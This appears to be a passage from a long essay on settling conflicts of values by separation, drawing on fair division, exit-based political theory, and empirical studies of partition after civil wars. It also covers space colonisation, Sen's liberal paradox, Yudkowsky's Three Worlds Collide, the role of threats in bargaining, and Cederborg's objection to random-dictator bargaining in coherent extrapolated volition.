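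Both teams hid people's positions but not their values. Participants didn't know which patient they would be, or how well placed they would be in the group, but they still knew what they believed about life, death and fairness. An ecologist could take part in any of these experiments and make every choice by an ecologist's values. The results are therefore good evidence that people become less partial when they don't know how a decision will affect them, but much weaker evidence that an ecologist would compromise with the welfarists after imagining being one.

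## When is it better for each side to have its own territory?

To compromise, the ecologists and the welfarists must agree about everything they share, from wolves to termites. If they divide the world instead, they need to agree only on the boundary and on rules for whatever crosses it, such as rivers, smoke, migrating birds and people who want to move. Neither side has to persuade the other, and either can later change its own policies without renegotiating.

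Separation works well if each side cares mainly about what happens in its own territory. Two monastic orders that disagree about the rule of silence can live happily in neighbouring valleys. The ecologists and the welfarists fit this condition badly, because the welfarists care just as much about an antelope's suffering on the ecologists' side of the boundary. Many other conflicts come closer to meeting it, including many over religion, schooling, taxes and the kind of town people want to live in.

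### Dividing two regions

Two communities, A and B, are dividing a country that has a northern and a southern region. A values the north at 70 points and the south at 30, while B values the north at 40 and the south at 60. Within each region, every acre is as good as any other, so half of the north is worth 35 points to A.

If they halve each region, A gets 35 + 15 = 50 points and B gets 20 + 30 = 50. Both do better if A takes the whole of the north and B takes the whole of the south, which gives A 70 and B 60. B may still complain that A has done better. If A hands over a fraction x of the north, their scores are equal when

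70 × (1 − x) = 60 + 40x

The answer is one eleventh, which leaves each of them with about 63.6 points.

The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor turned this idea into a general procedure called adjusted winner. Each item first goes to the side that gives it more points. The side with the higher total then hands over items, or parts of them, starting with those the two sides value most nearly alike, until the totals are equal.

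Equalising the scores treats one of A's points as worth the same as one of B's, although their scales are arbitrary. Envy-freeness avoids this comparison. A division is envy-free if each party thinks its own share is at least as good as anyone else's. When A has the north and B has the south, A would get only 30 points from B's share and B would get 40 from A's, so neither envies the other. But halving both regions is also envy-free, and it leaves each side with fewer points than it could have had.

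Two parties can always divide land without envy if one cuts it into two shares and the other chooses. How well each does depends on what the cutter knows about the other's values. If A cuts without knowing B's values, its safest plan is to make two shares that it values at 50 each, one with five-sevenths of the north and the other with the rest of the land. B picks the second share and scores about 71.4. If A knows B's values, it can put the north and slightly less than a sixth of the south in one share. B then takes the rest of the south, which it values at just over 50, and A scores almost 75.

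| Division | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Halve each region | 50 | 50 |
| A takes the north, B the south | 70 | 60 |
| The same, but one eleventh of the north goes to B | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| A cuts without knowing B's values, B chooses | 50 | 71.4 |
| A cuts knowing B's values, B chooses | almost 75 | just over 50 |

Envy-free divisions are much harder to find with more parties. In 2016, Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie published a method that works for any number of parties in a limited number of steps, but the limit grows extremely fast as the number of parties increases.

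### When a boundary wastes value

A and B gain from separation because they value the two regions differently. If both valued each region at 50 points, no boundary could give them a combined total above 100, so they would gain nothing by separating instead of halving everything.

They might do better by sharing the country. If they could run all of it in a way that served both sets of values, and this hybrid were worth 80 points to each side, each would lose more than 16 points by separating, since the best equal division gives each 63.6. They might still separate if they doubted that they could agree on the details. If failing to agree would leave them halving each region, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 45%.

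The ecologists and the welfarists would probably do worse by separating than by compromising, even if neither cared what happened across the boundary. Suppose every continent had the same mixture of animals and each side scored in proportion to the land it controlled. Equal shares of land would give each side 50 points, no more than it would expect from an evenly matched fight. A compromise on Tomasik's frontier can give each side about 62, because the welfarists can deal with the insects everywhere while the ecologists keep the large animals everywhere. A boundary lets people trade one place for another, so it is most useful when they disagree about places or can't trade one issue for another.

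### Sorting people into communities

A boundary can settle a conflict of values only if people with similar values live on the same side of it. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout described how this could happen without anyone planning it. Towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, and people move to the town that suits them best. Suppose one town has 60 ecologists and 40 welfarists, and another has 40 ecologists and 60 welfarists. If each town votes on how to manage its woods, 80 of the 200 people lose. But if the losing voters swap towns, everyone gets the policy they wanted.

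Tiebout's argument relies on the strong assumptions that people can move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. It also requires that their incomes don't depend on where they live and that no town's policies affect its neighbours.

Social scientists call leaving a group "exit" and voting, complaining or arguing from inside it "voice". The essay *exit voice and empire* (2014) explains why many people find exit more attractive. Voice is slow, requires persuasion and coalitions, and often ends with some people coercing others, while people can exit quickly and peacefully. Several writers have designed societies around exit.

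The American philosopher Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a framework for utopia. He thought people differ too much for any one kind of community to be best for all of them, so they should be free to start communities of any kind, invite others to join, and leave if they choose. A community could abolish private property or enforce strict religious rules, though Nozick wouldn't allow a state to do either. A central authority would settle conflicts between communities and protect people's right to leave, but it wouldn't tell communities how to live.

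In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas compares a free society to a group of islands whose inhabitants tolerate each other. He argues from freedom of conscience that people should be able to live with others in the way they think right, even if outsiders consider their community illiberal or unjust. In his view, the state should not reform such communities or bind them into one nation, and a member's main protection against the community is the freedom to leave it.

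The blogger Scott Alexander's version is a thought experiment, *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He begins with a problem for ordinary liberalism, which lets people do as they like unless they harm others. What people do also changes the community around them, often for the worse. When Alexander was on a diet, for example, his colleagues left open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. If we ignore indirect harms like this, we neglect something that matters to people, but if we count them, everyone has a reason to control everyone else, because almost anything might weaken society.

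Alexander therefore imagines a world where people choose their community as well as their own behaviour. A wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives found towns with strict sexual morals, and others found towns that ban slurs or leave business unregulated. Only people who agree with a community's charter may join it. A united government called UniGov keeps the peace between the islands and guarantees everyone's right to leave.

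### The cost of leaving

Alexander himself doubts that many people would use this right. Few Americans move for political reasons, even though their fifty states have different taxes, schools and gun laws and many of them say they prefer the policies of neighboring Canada. Their homes, jobs, friends and families keep them where they are. He thinks that, in practice, the people able to leave their countries are very poor refugees with nothing to lose and the very rich.

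Some communities make leaving expensive. One example is the Hutterites, Christians who live in colonies and own their property in common. When a colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had joined another church, the expelled members asked for a share of its assets. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1970 that they had no right to any.

Kukathas accepts that leaving may be very hard, but he argues that people can be free to do something even if they would lose a great deal by doing it. This may be right about freedom, but exit in these designs is also meant to protect people from oppression. Alexander hopes that people who can leave will be harder to oppress, because a town that mistreats its workers will soon have nobody to run its factories. That protection is much weaker if most of the workers can't afford to go. UniGov would therefore pay for the journey, although it couldn't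 replace the family and friends that a person leaves behind.

Alexander concludes that the archipelago isn't a practical plan, and he puts more hope in subcultures, especially online. People can already spend most of their social lives among others who share their norms, without moving. This works for disputes about manners or what to read, but not for a dispute between an ecologist and a welfarist over a forest they both live beside.

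### Children and dissenting members

Children born into a community haven't chosen it, as its founders did. Alexander describes a group of conservative Christians who start a colony. Everyone there is happy until one couple's daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to a UniGov embassy and ask for a free ticket to another island, and UniGov will destroy any community that tries to stop her. Since younger children may not know that they can leave, or may feel too guilty to try, UniGov also enforces strict laws on how parents raise them. Every child takes a class about the other islands and learns how to contact UniGov.

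Nozick also thought that children should learn about the alternatives, but he saw that some parents would think it vital to keep them from finding out. The US Supreme Court dealt with the same conflict in 1972, when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about age 14, because further schooling would threaten the Amish way of life. Those children can still leave the community as adults, but with fewer qualifications than most people they would compete with for jobs.

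The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made a related objection in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002). She argued that the people with the most reason to leave a community are often the least able to. Girls in many patriarchal groups get less education than boys, marry early and learn to think of themselves as dependent on men. The right to leave also doesn't help a woman who loves her family and religion and wants to be treated fairly without giving them up.

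Kukathas replied that a state with the power to correct injustice within communities can also use that power to oppress them. Australian governments did this during the twentieth century when they took many Aboriginal children from their families, often claiming that it was for the children's own good. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal theorist Ayelet Shachar proposed dividing authority instead. A religious community might decide who is validly married, while the state decides how a couple divides its property after a divorce. If one authority fails to protect a woman, she can turn to the other for help on that matter without leaving her community.

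Okin's objection seems very damaging to Kukathas's version, which offers a mistreated member little protection except the freedom to leave. UniGov would protect her much better, but this requires a central government that inspects families and chooses part of every child's education. A community that joined the archipelago to keep outside ideas away from its children would have to give up much of what it wanted.

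### Who enforces the common rules?

Every design for living apart leaves some questions that the communities must settle together. All of them fund UniGov's army, which is there to stop any community from invading another. UniGov also limits pollution that crosses between islands and prevents communities from broadcasting to others that don't want to listen. If parents use one island's expensive schools and then move away to avoid its taxes, UniGov taxes them in their new home.

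These rules require value judgments. UniGov has to decide when strict parenting becomes abuse, what counts as coercing someone to stay and which effects on a neighbour are harms. An ecologist might say that removing the wolves from one island harms ecosystems on the next one. Separation is useful if people who disagree about how to live can still agree on these rules, because UniGov has to impose any rules they don't agree on.

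An enforcer strong enough to protect every community could also conquer them all. Kukathas avoids part of the danger by giving the common authority very little to do, though this leaves weak communities and weak members with less protection. Alexander has the wizard set up UniGov, and imagines the islanders are patriotic about the archipelago as a whole and proud to pay its taxes. His scheme depends heavily on that feeling, since otherwise the larger islands would have to agree to arm a government that could defeat them.

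### How many territories should there be?

Every territory also has to pay for a government. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore imagine people spread along a line, with neighbours who want similar policies. Each country's government sits in the middle of its territory, and people are worse off the further they are from it. A larger country shares the cost of government among more taxpayers, but more of them live under policies they dislike.

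To see the trade-off in numbers, take a line 80 units long with people evenly spaced along it. In a country of length s, each person pays 400/s points for the government and loses one point for every unit of distance from it. The average distance is s/4, so the average cost to each person is

400/s + s/4

With one country, each person loses an average of 25 points, 5 from taxes and 20 from the gap between government policy and what they want. With two countries, the loss is 10 + 10 = 20 points, and with four it is 20 + 5 = 25. Two is the best number, because with four countries the extra taxes outweigh the benefit of policies closer to what people want. A higher cost of government would favour fewer countries, and stronger feelings about policy would favour more.

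Losses vary widely around the average. With two countries, someone in the middle of one loses only the 10 points paid in tax, while someone at the border loses another 20 points from distance. People near the border therefore have a reason to break away, even if this raises everyone else's taxes. Alesina and Spolaore find that democratic voting generally leads to more countries than would be efficient. They also find that free trade makes small countries more viable, because a country that can sell abroad depends less on a large home market.

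The model assumes that people who live near each other want similar things, and people who share a religion or language often do live near each other. But if ecologists and welfarists live on the same streets, the policies of smaller countries won't be any closer to what each person wants unless people move first.

### What happened after civil wars

The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann made the best-known argument for partition in two articles published in 1996 and 1998. When a state collapses, each ethnic group has to defend itself, and its preparations frighten the others. If the groups live among each other, isolated villages are hard to defend, so each group has a reason to strike first. The fighting hardens people's loyalties until no group will trust its safety to a shared government. Kaufmann thought the war then couldn't end until the groups lived in separate regions they could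 defend, even if this meant moving large numbers of people.

In *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, Sambanis (2000) tested this argument on a list of 125 civil wars since 1944, of which 21 led to partition. He counted a war as ending in partition if both the borders and the distribution of the population changed. Peace lasted at least two years after 16 of the 21 partitions (76%), compared with 77 of the other 104 cases (74%). Eight of those 104 wars were still going on, and excluding them raises the second figure to 80%. After accounting for other differences between the wars, Sambanis concluded that partition doesn't help prevent a war from starting again. In an earlier version of the study, *Ethnic partition as a solution to ethnic war*, Sambanis (1999) suggested that bringing ethnic groups together might be a better strategy, but that establishing fair government that people could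 trust was most important.

The main problem with these comparisons is that partition doesn't follow a random sample of wars. Sambanis found that it was more likely after ethnic or religious wars, after wars with many deaths and refugees, and after a truce or a rebel victory. If partition usually follows the worst wars, it could look useless even if it helped, just as a medicine given only to the sickest patients might. It could also look better than it is, if rebels strong enough to win a state are also strong enough to deter another attack. Researchers can control for the differences they have measured, but 21 partitions are too few to separate many causes. Partition may also have caused some of the deaths and displacement, as Sambanis acknowledges for India and Cyprus.

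Later researchers reached different conclusions from almost the same data. In 2007 Thomas Chapman and Philip Roeder reanalysed 72 ethnic civil wars from Sambanis's list. They counted only the seven partitions that had created an internationally recognised state, and found that partition was the only outcome that significantly improved the chances of two years of peace. In *What's in a Line?* (2009), Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl repeated the analysis and got the same figures. But the effect fell by almost half and lost statistical significance when they looked only at whether full-scale war returned. It also lost significance when they kept only the 39 wars in which a group was fighting for self-rule, the wars Chapman and Roeder's theory was about.

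The estimated effect of partition on peace depends heavily on how two wars in Croatia are classified. Croatia broke away from Yugoslavia in a war in 1991, and Croatian Serbs then fought to break away from Croatia until 1995. Chapman and Roeder recorded no partition after the first war and a successful one after the second. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out that Croatia won independence in the first war and that the Serbs lost the second. When they corrected this, the estimated effect fell by 44%.

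They also compiled their own list of 145 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, with 12 clear partitions, or up to 22 counting doubtful cases. They found that partition doesn't work in general and probably works only under very limited conditions. However, they describe their evidence as only suggestive.

Carter Johnson argued in 2008 that partition brings peace if it separates the groups almost completely. But he compared complete partitions only with incomplete ones, so his results can't show that either is better than staying together. Cyprus, one of the disputed cases, fits more than one explanation. A partial partition in 1964 left Greek and Turkish Cypriots living close together, and further violence followed in 1967 and 1974. Turkey's invasion in 1974 led to a complete separation, and the island has had no war since. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reply that violence between the communities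 had nearly stopped after 1964 because Turkey credibly threatened to invade. A coup backed by officers from Greece provoked the invasion. Ethiopia and Eritrea separated completely in 1993 but fought a war over territory from 1998 to 2000.

A new boundary can also start conflicts. Croatia's independence turned its Serbs into a minority in a new state, and some of them took up arms. The partition of India sent refugees into the north-east, where they displaced tribal peoples from their land and contributed to later rebellions. Even two homogeneous states may fight over where the border should be.

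This is decent evidence against the idea that partition reliably ends ethnic wars. It is weaker evidence about whether separation settles conflicts of values, because these wars were also about land, power and fear of attack, and most could have broken out between groups with identical values. The studies also leave out peaceful partitions, such as the division of Czechoslovakia in 1993, because they cover only whether war resumed. People who separate calmly over a disagreement about how to live may have much better prospects than people who separate after a war.

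### Dividing space

Dividing galaxies between groups is the most favourable case for separation, and also the largest. In Forethought's example, people with common-sense values take the Milky Way and total utilitarians take the other galaxies. Both groups get a future close to the best they can imagine, even if one group's share is far smaller than the other's.

This division can please both sides even though it is very uneven. Tomasik puts the Milky Way at 100 to 400 billion stars and the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around it, at about 200 trillion, so the common-sense group takes at most 0.2% of the supercluster's stars. That is plenty for people who want good lives on habitable planets, and the utilitarians lose very little. Both sides gain mainly because one of them needs only a tiny share to get nearly everything it wants, whereas in the two-region example they gained because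 they wanted different places.

If both groups always wanted more and valued every galaxy equally, a boundary would give each only its proportional share. Forethought warns that more people may come to want things without limit as they get richer. They might want to own more galaxies than a rival, or to fill them with shrines to themselves. A bargain made while most people's wants are modest could satisfy them with a small share, but the same people might demand much more if they bargained after becoming enormously rich.

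Tomasik also thinks space would be easiest to divide before anybody sets out, because distance would make later bargaining very slow. The supercluster is 110 million light-years across. If each galaxy's inhabitants sent delegates by radio to a congress at its centre, the furthest would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take another 55 million years to get back. Even in a congress for the Milky Way alone, each round would take about 100,000 years.

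If the factions divide up the territory before they set out, each can cheat by settling more than its share. The others might not find out for millions of years, and the cheats could destroy any inspectors the others sent. If every ship instead carries one agreed mixture of their values, a faction gains nothing by sending extra ships, since they would spread everyone else's values too. Each galaxy would also contain members of every faction, who could watch each other and settle most disputes locally. But one faction might still destroy the others in a galaxy, and the rest of the supercluster would have trouble finding out, let alone stopping it.

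The mixture is harder to cheat on, but it gives up the gains available when the sides want different places. In the two-region example, using the same mixture in both regions is equivalent to splitting each region in half, and gives A and B 50 points each instead of about 63.6. If the factions can design a hybrid worth 80 to each, the mixture is both more valuable and harder to cheat on. For the groups in Forethought's example, separate regions look much better as long as each group can trust the other to stay within its boundary.

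Both plans also depend on the settlers keeping the values they left with. Tomasik thinks this would be very hard to guarantee for minds that keep learning and changing for billions of years. If galaxies rarely communicate, their values might diverge enough to cause conflict, even between galaxies that started with the same mixture.

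## What if one side cares about what the other does in its own territory?

Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists divide the world in half, with similar animal populations in each half. If the ecologists only want some wild country of their own, half the world may be worth nearly 100 points to them. The welfarists can end the suffering on their side, but half of the world's suffering continues across the boundary, so they score 50. Moving the boundary doesn't solve the problem, because the welfarists would need 80% of the land to score 80.

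The welfarists have preferences about what happens in another party's territory, even when it doesn't affect their own. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, calls these "meddling preferences". He imagines a law-abiding sect whose members spend their own money on paperclips and stack boxes of them in their garages. By ordinary liberal standards this is their own business, like collecting stamps or being a Mormon. But many theories of value rank whole worlds by how much happiness or beauty they contain, so what is in the garages can affect the ranking.

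Some of these preferences are serious. Someone who objects to child abuse in a neighbour's living room is also objecting to what another person does at home, and few people would tell them to mind their own business. Putting a boundary between the neighbours would hide the abuse but wouldn't stop it.

### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that when people care about each other's private choices, even a little personal freedom can conflict with what everybody wants. His example has a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the lewd man read it. The lewd man most wants the prude to have to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

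| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Now let each man decide one thing: whether he reads the book himself when the alternative is that nobody does.

1. The prude doesn't want to read it, so it is better for nobody to read it than for the prude to.
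2. The lewd man does want to read it, so it is better for him to read it than for nobody to.
3. Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so it is better for the prude to read it than for the lewd man to.

Each outcome is now worse than one of the others, so whatever society chooses, it will either overrule a man about his own reading or choose something that both men like less than an available alternative. Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can work for every possible set of preferences, let at least two people decide one such matter each, and respect unanimous preferences while also avoiding cycles like this one.

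If both men do as they like, the lewd man reads the book. Since both would prefer the prude to read it, they could make a deal in which the prude promises to read it and the lewd man promises not to. The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights when using them would backfire. The prude has a reason to waive his, because if he refuses the book, the lewd man will read it. Sen doubted that a deal would solve the problem, because each man would be tempted to cheat, and enforcing it would require somebody to check what they were reading in private.

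Robert Nozick thought it was a mistake to treat rights as part of a ranking of outcomes. In his view, people use their rights to settle some features of the world, and society chooses among the remaining options. Once each man has decided about his own reading, society has nothing left to choose, and the lewd man reads the book. This avoids the cycle by accepting an outcome even though both men prefer a different one.

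Sen thought that unanimous preferences sometimes deserve less weight. The two men agree that the prude should read the book, but only because each cares about what the other reads. Someone who respects other people's freedom may care what they read without wanting that preference to count. If either man takes this attitude, their agreement no longer decides who reads the book, and the lewd man can read it. I would accept this for novels, but it's a bad answer for someone who wants their neighbours to stop beating their children. Sen's theorem doesn't determine which choices are private, and most real disputes about other people's territory are about which choices are private.

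### Three species who can't leave each other alone

*Three Worlds Collide*, a novella that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published online in 2009, applies the problem to whole species. A human starship meets two groups of aliens, the first of which are the Babyeaters, who love their children and eat nearly all of them. According to the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a parent may have a hundred children, of whom only one can survive. The children can talk, and they scream as the adults eat them. The practice began to prevent starvation. The Babyeaters could now redesign themselves to have one child each, but the sacrifice has become the centre of their morality, and their word for "good" means to eat children.

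One of the crew wonders whether they could persuade the Babyeaters that eating their children is wrong. The ship's expert on alien psychology warns that success might be a disaster, because the Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness and would hunt themselves to extinction if they came to believe they had done something so terrible. The Babyeaters also have views about how other species should live. In some of their science fiction, aliens who don't eat their children are monsters that must be exterminated.

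The other aliens, the Superhappies, have much better technology. They have ended their own suffering and can't tolerate anyone else's. They want to stop the Babyeaters from eating conscious children, but also to stop humans from raising children who feel pain. This puts humans in the same position with the Superhappies as the Babyeaters are in with humans.

The Superhappies propose that all three species partly change their values. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young became conscious, and humans would give up pain and embarrassment. In return, humans and Superhappies would begin to produce and eat infants that weren't yet conscious, and the Superhappies would take up human art and humour. Eating infants works as compensation because the Babyeaters care about what other species do, and by their values the universe improves whenever a human eats a baby.

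The Babyeaters refuse, and the Superhappies plan to change them by force. In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, the humans accept the proposal. In the other, the crew destroy the star of Huygens, the colony that links Earth to the aliens, and many colonists don't escape in time.

| Option | Cost to humans | Cost to Babyeaters | Cost to Superhappies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three change part way | They lose pain and embarrassment, and start to eat infants | They lose the conscious sacrifice at the centre of their morality | They take on values they never wanted |
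| All contact ends | They know the Babyeaters' children are still dying | They can't convert anyone else | They know that children of both species still suffer |
| Only the humans cut themselves off | They lose Huygens and many of its people | The Superhappies remake them by force | They can't help human children |
| The Superhappies remake the others and change nothing themselves | They lose pain and their say in the matter | They lose the sacrifice and get nothing in return | They must use force, but keep their own values |

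Changing everyone part way is a compromise only for those who consent, even if it looks fair. The Babyeaters rejected the change, so it is imposed on them even though they are compensated. The humans in the first ending do consent, though they know how much stronger the Superhappies are.

Readers who commented on *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter before the endings, also thought the humans had bargained badly, since they were giving up part of their identity in exchange for neighbours who told jokes. One reader suggested a narrower deal in which people would be born unable to feel pain but could switch it on later. This would answer the objection that children can't consent to pain, and still let adults live as they do now. Another wondered what would happen to the Superhappies if every species they met changed their values in the same direction. A species that keeps merging with others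 might lose most of what it originally cared about, even if each merger was fair.

How much the humans would lose by becoming more like the Superhappies is also debatable. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* points out that the Superhappies have friends, create new things and explore, so they aren't idle pleasure-seekers. That might reassure someone who fears an empty life of bliss, but it wouldn't reassure someone who thinks grief is part of loving people.

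Cutting contact stops the Superhappies from changing humans, but it doesn't settle the conflict for anyone who cares about the children on the other side.

### Paying the other side to stop

People who object to something across a boundary can offer to pay for it to end. In Tomasik's example of the company whose training method makes robots suffer, the robots' defenders could try to pay the company to stop using the method instead of seeking a law. Suppose the method saves the company $10 million a year, and the defenders would pay up to $15 million a year to end it. Both sides gain from any annual payment between those figures. Forethought is hopeful about deals like this, because a minority that cares about digital minds could greatly improve those minds' lives if most people were nearly indifferent and the improvements were cheap.

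The objectors pay for this remedy only because the company had the right to use the method. If the company needed permission from the robots' defenders, it would have to offer them more than $15 million, which is more than the method is worth to it. It would give up the method and bear the $10 million cost itself. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining is easy, the parties may end a harmful activity whoever has the right to decide, but who holds that right determines who pays.

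Payment fails if the people who object are too poor. The robots have no money of their own, and if their defenders can raise only $6 million, the suffering continues however much the defenders care. Even a rich movement may fail to raise enough, because each supporter would prefer the others to pay. Payment can also make things worse for people who hold the matter sacred, as it did for the absolutists in the experiments on Israeli and Palestinian peace deals.

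Payments can also encourage the practice they are meant to end. Once the first company has received $12 million to stop, a second company may adopt the painful method just to receive the same offer. The defenders need to know what the second company would have done if nobody had been willing to pay, which is again the problem of counterfactual trust. They also need to check that a company they have paid has stopped, which may be difficult if the suffering takes place inside a computer.

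### Minimum standards

The parties can agree on some rules that apply in every territory, instead of buying out each offender. Suppose again that the world consists of two identical halves, but both sides now care about all of it. As in the earlier example, the welfarists put 60 points on insects and 40 on large animals, and the ecologists put 30 on insects and 70 on large animals. If each side controls one half, both score 50.

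If a rule banned leaving insects to suffer anywhere, the welfarists would gain another 30 points and the ecologists would lose 15. The ecologists would refuse this rule by itself, since it would leave them with 35. But they might accept it alongside a rule that protects large animals everywhere, which would give the ecologists 35 points and take 20 from the welfarists.

| Arrangement | Welfarists | Ecologists |
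|---|---|---|
| Each side governs its own half | 50 | 50 |
| Insect rule everywhere | 80 | 35 |
| Insect rule and large-animal rule everywhere | 60 | 70 |

With both rules in force, the boundary no longer affects the animals, and the two sides are back at the compromise they could have reached without a boundary. When both sides care about the whole world, each common standard moves them from separation towards compromise. A standard helps both sides only if it comes with some concession in return.

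Minimum standards work best when they forbid something that matters enormously to the objectors and very little to everyone else. The burden falls on people who wanted to do the forbidden thing and on whoever pays for inspectors. Those who follow the standard may not have agreed to it. Forethought notes that many countries gave up slave trading and slave ownership under pressure from Britain, and the slave owners did not agree willingly.

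Standards fail if one side considers the forbidden practice essential. The Babyeaters couldn't accept a ban on eating conscious children and still live by their own values. Standards also fail if each side keeps adding to its list of intolerable things, because eventually the rules leave nothing for either side to decide in its own territory.

### A norm of respecting boundaries

The easiest remedy is for people to tolerate most of what they dislike in each other's territory. Carlsmith defends such a norm, though he doesn't think it requires indifference. He thinks we should give some weight to what other agents want, help them on their own terms when that takes little sacrifice, and not take over their affairs just because we could use their resources better. In his view, if a human woke up among peaceful aliens who spent everything they had on paperclips, felt no pain and had little happiness,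 the human should mostly leave them alone.

The norm has exceptions. Parents may not torture their children at home, and countries may sometimes intervene to stop a genocide in another country. Carlsmith observes that such interventions often stop a boundary violation within the other side's territory. A parent who tortures a child, for example, is crossing the child's own boundary. This explains why the Babyeaters differ so much from the paperclip makers. He points out that the humans in Yudkowsky's story still look for ways to preserve Babyeater culture while saving the children.

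Under the norm, people who object have to live with what they consider a waste. That seems a reasonable sacrifice for peace when their only complaint is that somebody's garage could contain something better. But if the norm protects the wrong things, most of the harm falls on victims inside the boundary, who had no part in agreeing to the norm.

A norm of respecting boundaries also gives the ecologists and the welfarists little help, because it can settle a dispute only between people who agree about who has boundaries. If an antelope has a boundary of its own, the welfarists can treat predation as a violation of it, and if it doesn't, they are meddling with the ecologists' land. Carlsmith acknowledges that questions about ownership are very difficult, and asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory. He also expects new conflicts once people can create suffering minds on personal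 computers.

### Why caring about other territories invites threats

A person who cares only about their own territory is hard to threaten without invading it. But in Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals everywhere, so Alice can pressure him from her own land. She doesn't care about animals at all, but threatens to mistreat a large number of them unless he gives her resources. If Bob refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he agrees, Alice spends the resources on things he considers worthless. Either way, he probably thinks the world is worse than it would have been without her.

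An ordinary moral trade, such as Victoria and Paul's, doesn't have this result. A threat resembles an offer to stop, but Alice would otherwise have had no reason to cause the harm she offers to prevent.

The Superhappies have the same weakness. One reader of the story proposed that the crew threaten to destroy the route to the Babyeaters unless the Superhappies left humanity unchanged. The threat has force only because the Superhappies badly want to save the Babyeaters' children.

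Threats can do great damage even if people rarely carry them out, because it may be much cheaper to make something terrible than to make something equally good. Suppose that all the world's resources could produce 100 points of good by Bob's values, and that each unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good. If people spend 99% of resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats, the total is

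99 − (1 × 100) = −1

Bob would have preferred an empty world. Forethought adds that the result can be just as bad on views that limit how much value good things can add to the world but not how much bad things can subtract.

If everybody gave in to every threat, nobody would need to carry one out. But some people refuse, and those who make threats may misjudge who will refuse, or may carry out a threat to protect their reputation. Even if nobody carries out a threat, scrupulous people can lose most of what they have, because others extort from them and they won't extort in return.

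Defences against threats have drawbacks. Others have no reason to threaten someone who is known never to give in, but that person has to accept the harm if another party doesn't believe this. In 2018, the researcher Tobias Baumann proposed that an agent adopt a surrogate goal, something it didn't previously care about, so that threats target this goal instead of what it originally valued. This helps only if the other party believes that the agent cares about the surrogate enough to respond. The parties could also outlaw threats, but Forethought isn't sure that they would all accept such a law or that it would last. The law would also have to distinguish Alice from someone who sincerely wanted to mistreat animals and would accept money not to.

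### Bargaining from a random choice of dictator

Sincere ill will can be as powerful as a threat if the disagreement point allows for it. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory negotiate and vote. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry about the best-known proposal for combining everyone's values, applies this idea to people by giving each person a delegate. Delegates who care strongly about one issue can concentrate their influence on it. The aim was partly to protect minorities. For example, a few people who strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevent it if the rest didn't care much.

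Bostrom's delegates negotiate as if a random draw would settle the vote, with each delegate's chance of getting its way proportional to its votes. This amounts to bargaining with a randomly chosen dictator as the fallback. The draw never takes place, but the delegates compare every deal with what they would expect from it.

Thomas Cederborg objected to this in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), and Yudkowsky added a simplified version to the Arbital entry. Suppose that 99% of people would create a heaven worth 1 point to each of them, and an empty world would be worth 0. The remaining 1% would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each victim. For someone in the majority, the random draw is worth

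0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This person would be better off giving the 1% group all the world's resources if the group then used them for something worthless instead of hell. The group can therefore demand everything. The next table shows how much the majority would concede if the group's plans were less terrible.

| Harm done by the 1% group as dictator | Value of the draw to the majority | Most the majority would concede |
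|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1% of resources |
| 10 times as bad as heaven is good | 0.89 | 11% |
| 50 times | 0.49 | 51% |
| 100 times | −0.01 | Everything |

If a group makes up a fraction f of the population, the majority would concede everything once the harm is at least (1 − f)/f times as bad as heaven is good. A reader of Cederborg's essay suggested a smaller example with five people, a cake and one sadist who likes spanking. There, the spanking only has to be four times as bad for the others as the cake is good.

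These figures are the most the group could demand, and it might get less. Suppose it values controlling all the resources as highly as creating hell. If the two groups bargain as single parties by Nash's rule, the 1% group gets the share s that maximises

(1.01 − s) × (s − 0.01)

The hostile side gets 51% of the resources, compared with 1% if it had been harmless. If each of the 100 people bargains separately, the first bracket appears 99 times in the product, and the hostile person gets only 2%. But that share grows with the harm, reaching 100% when hell is 9,900 times as bad as heaven is good.

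Cederborg's original example has no such limit. His fanatics believe that heretics deserve the worst possible punishment, and a superintelligence could always devise something worse. Suppose the worst punishment is a million times as bad for a heretic as heaven is good. A 1% chance of it is then about 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, so the heretics' delegates would agree to a lesser but certain punishment that is thousands of times as bad as heaven is good. The fanatics haven't made a threat, because they sincerely prefer the worst punishment. Arbital's note accepts that this objection is enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

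### Other starting points

The delegates could vote instead of using the random draw. Voting would protect people from a group of 1%, but Cederborg points out that any solid majority, even one of 51%, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

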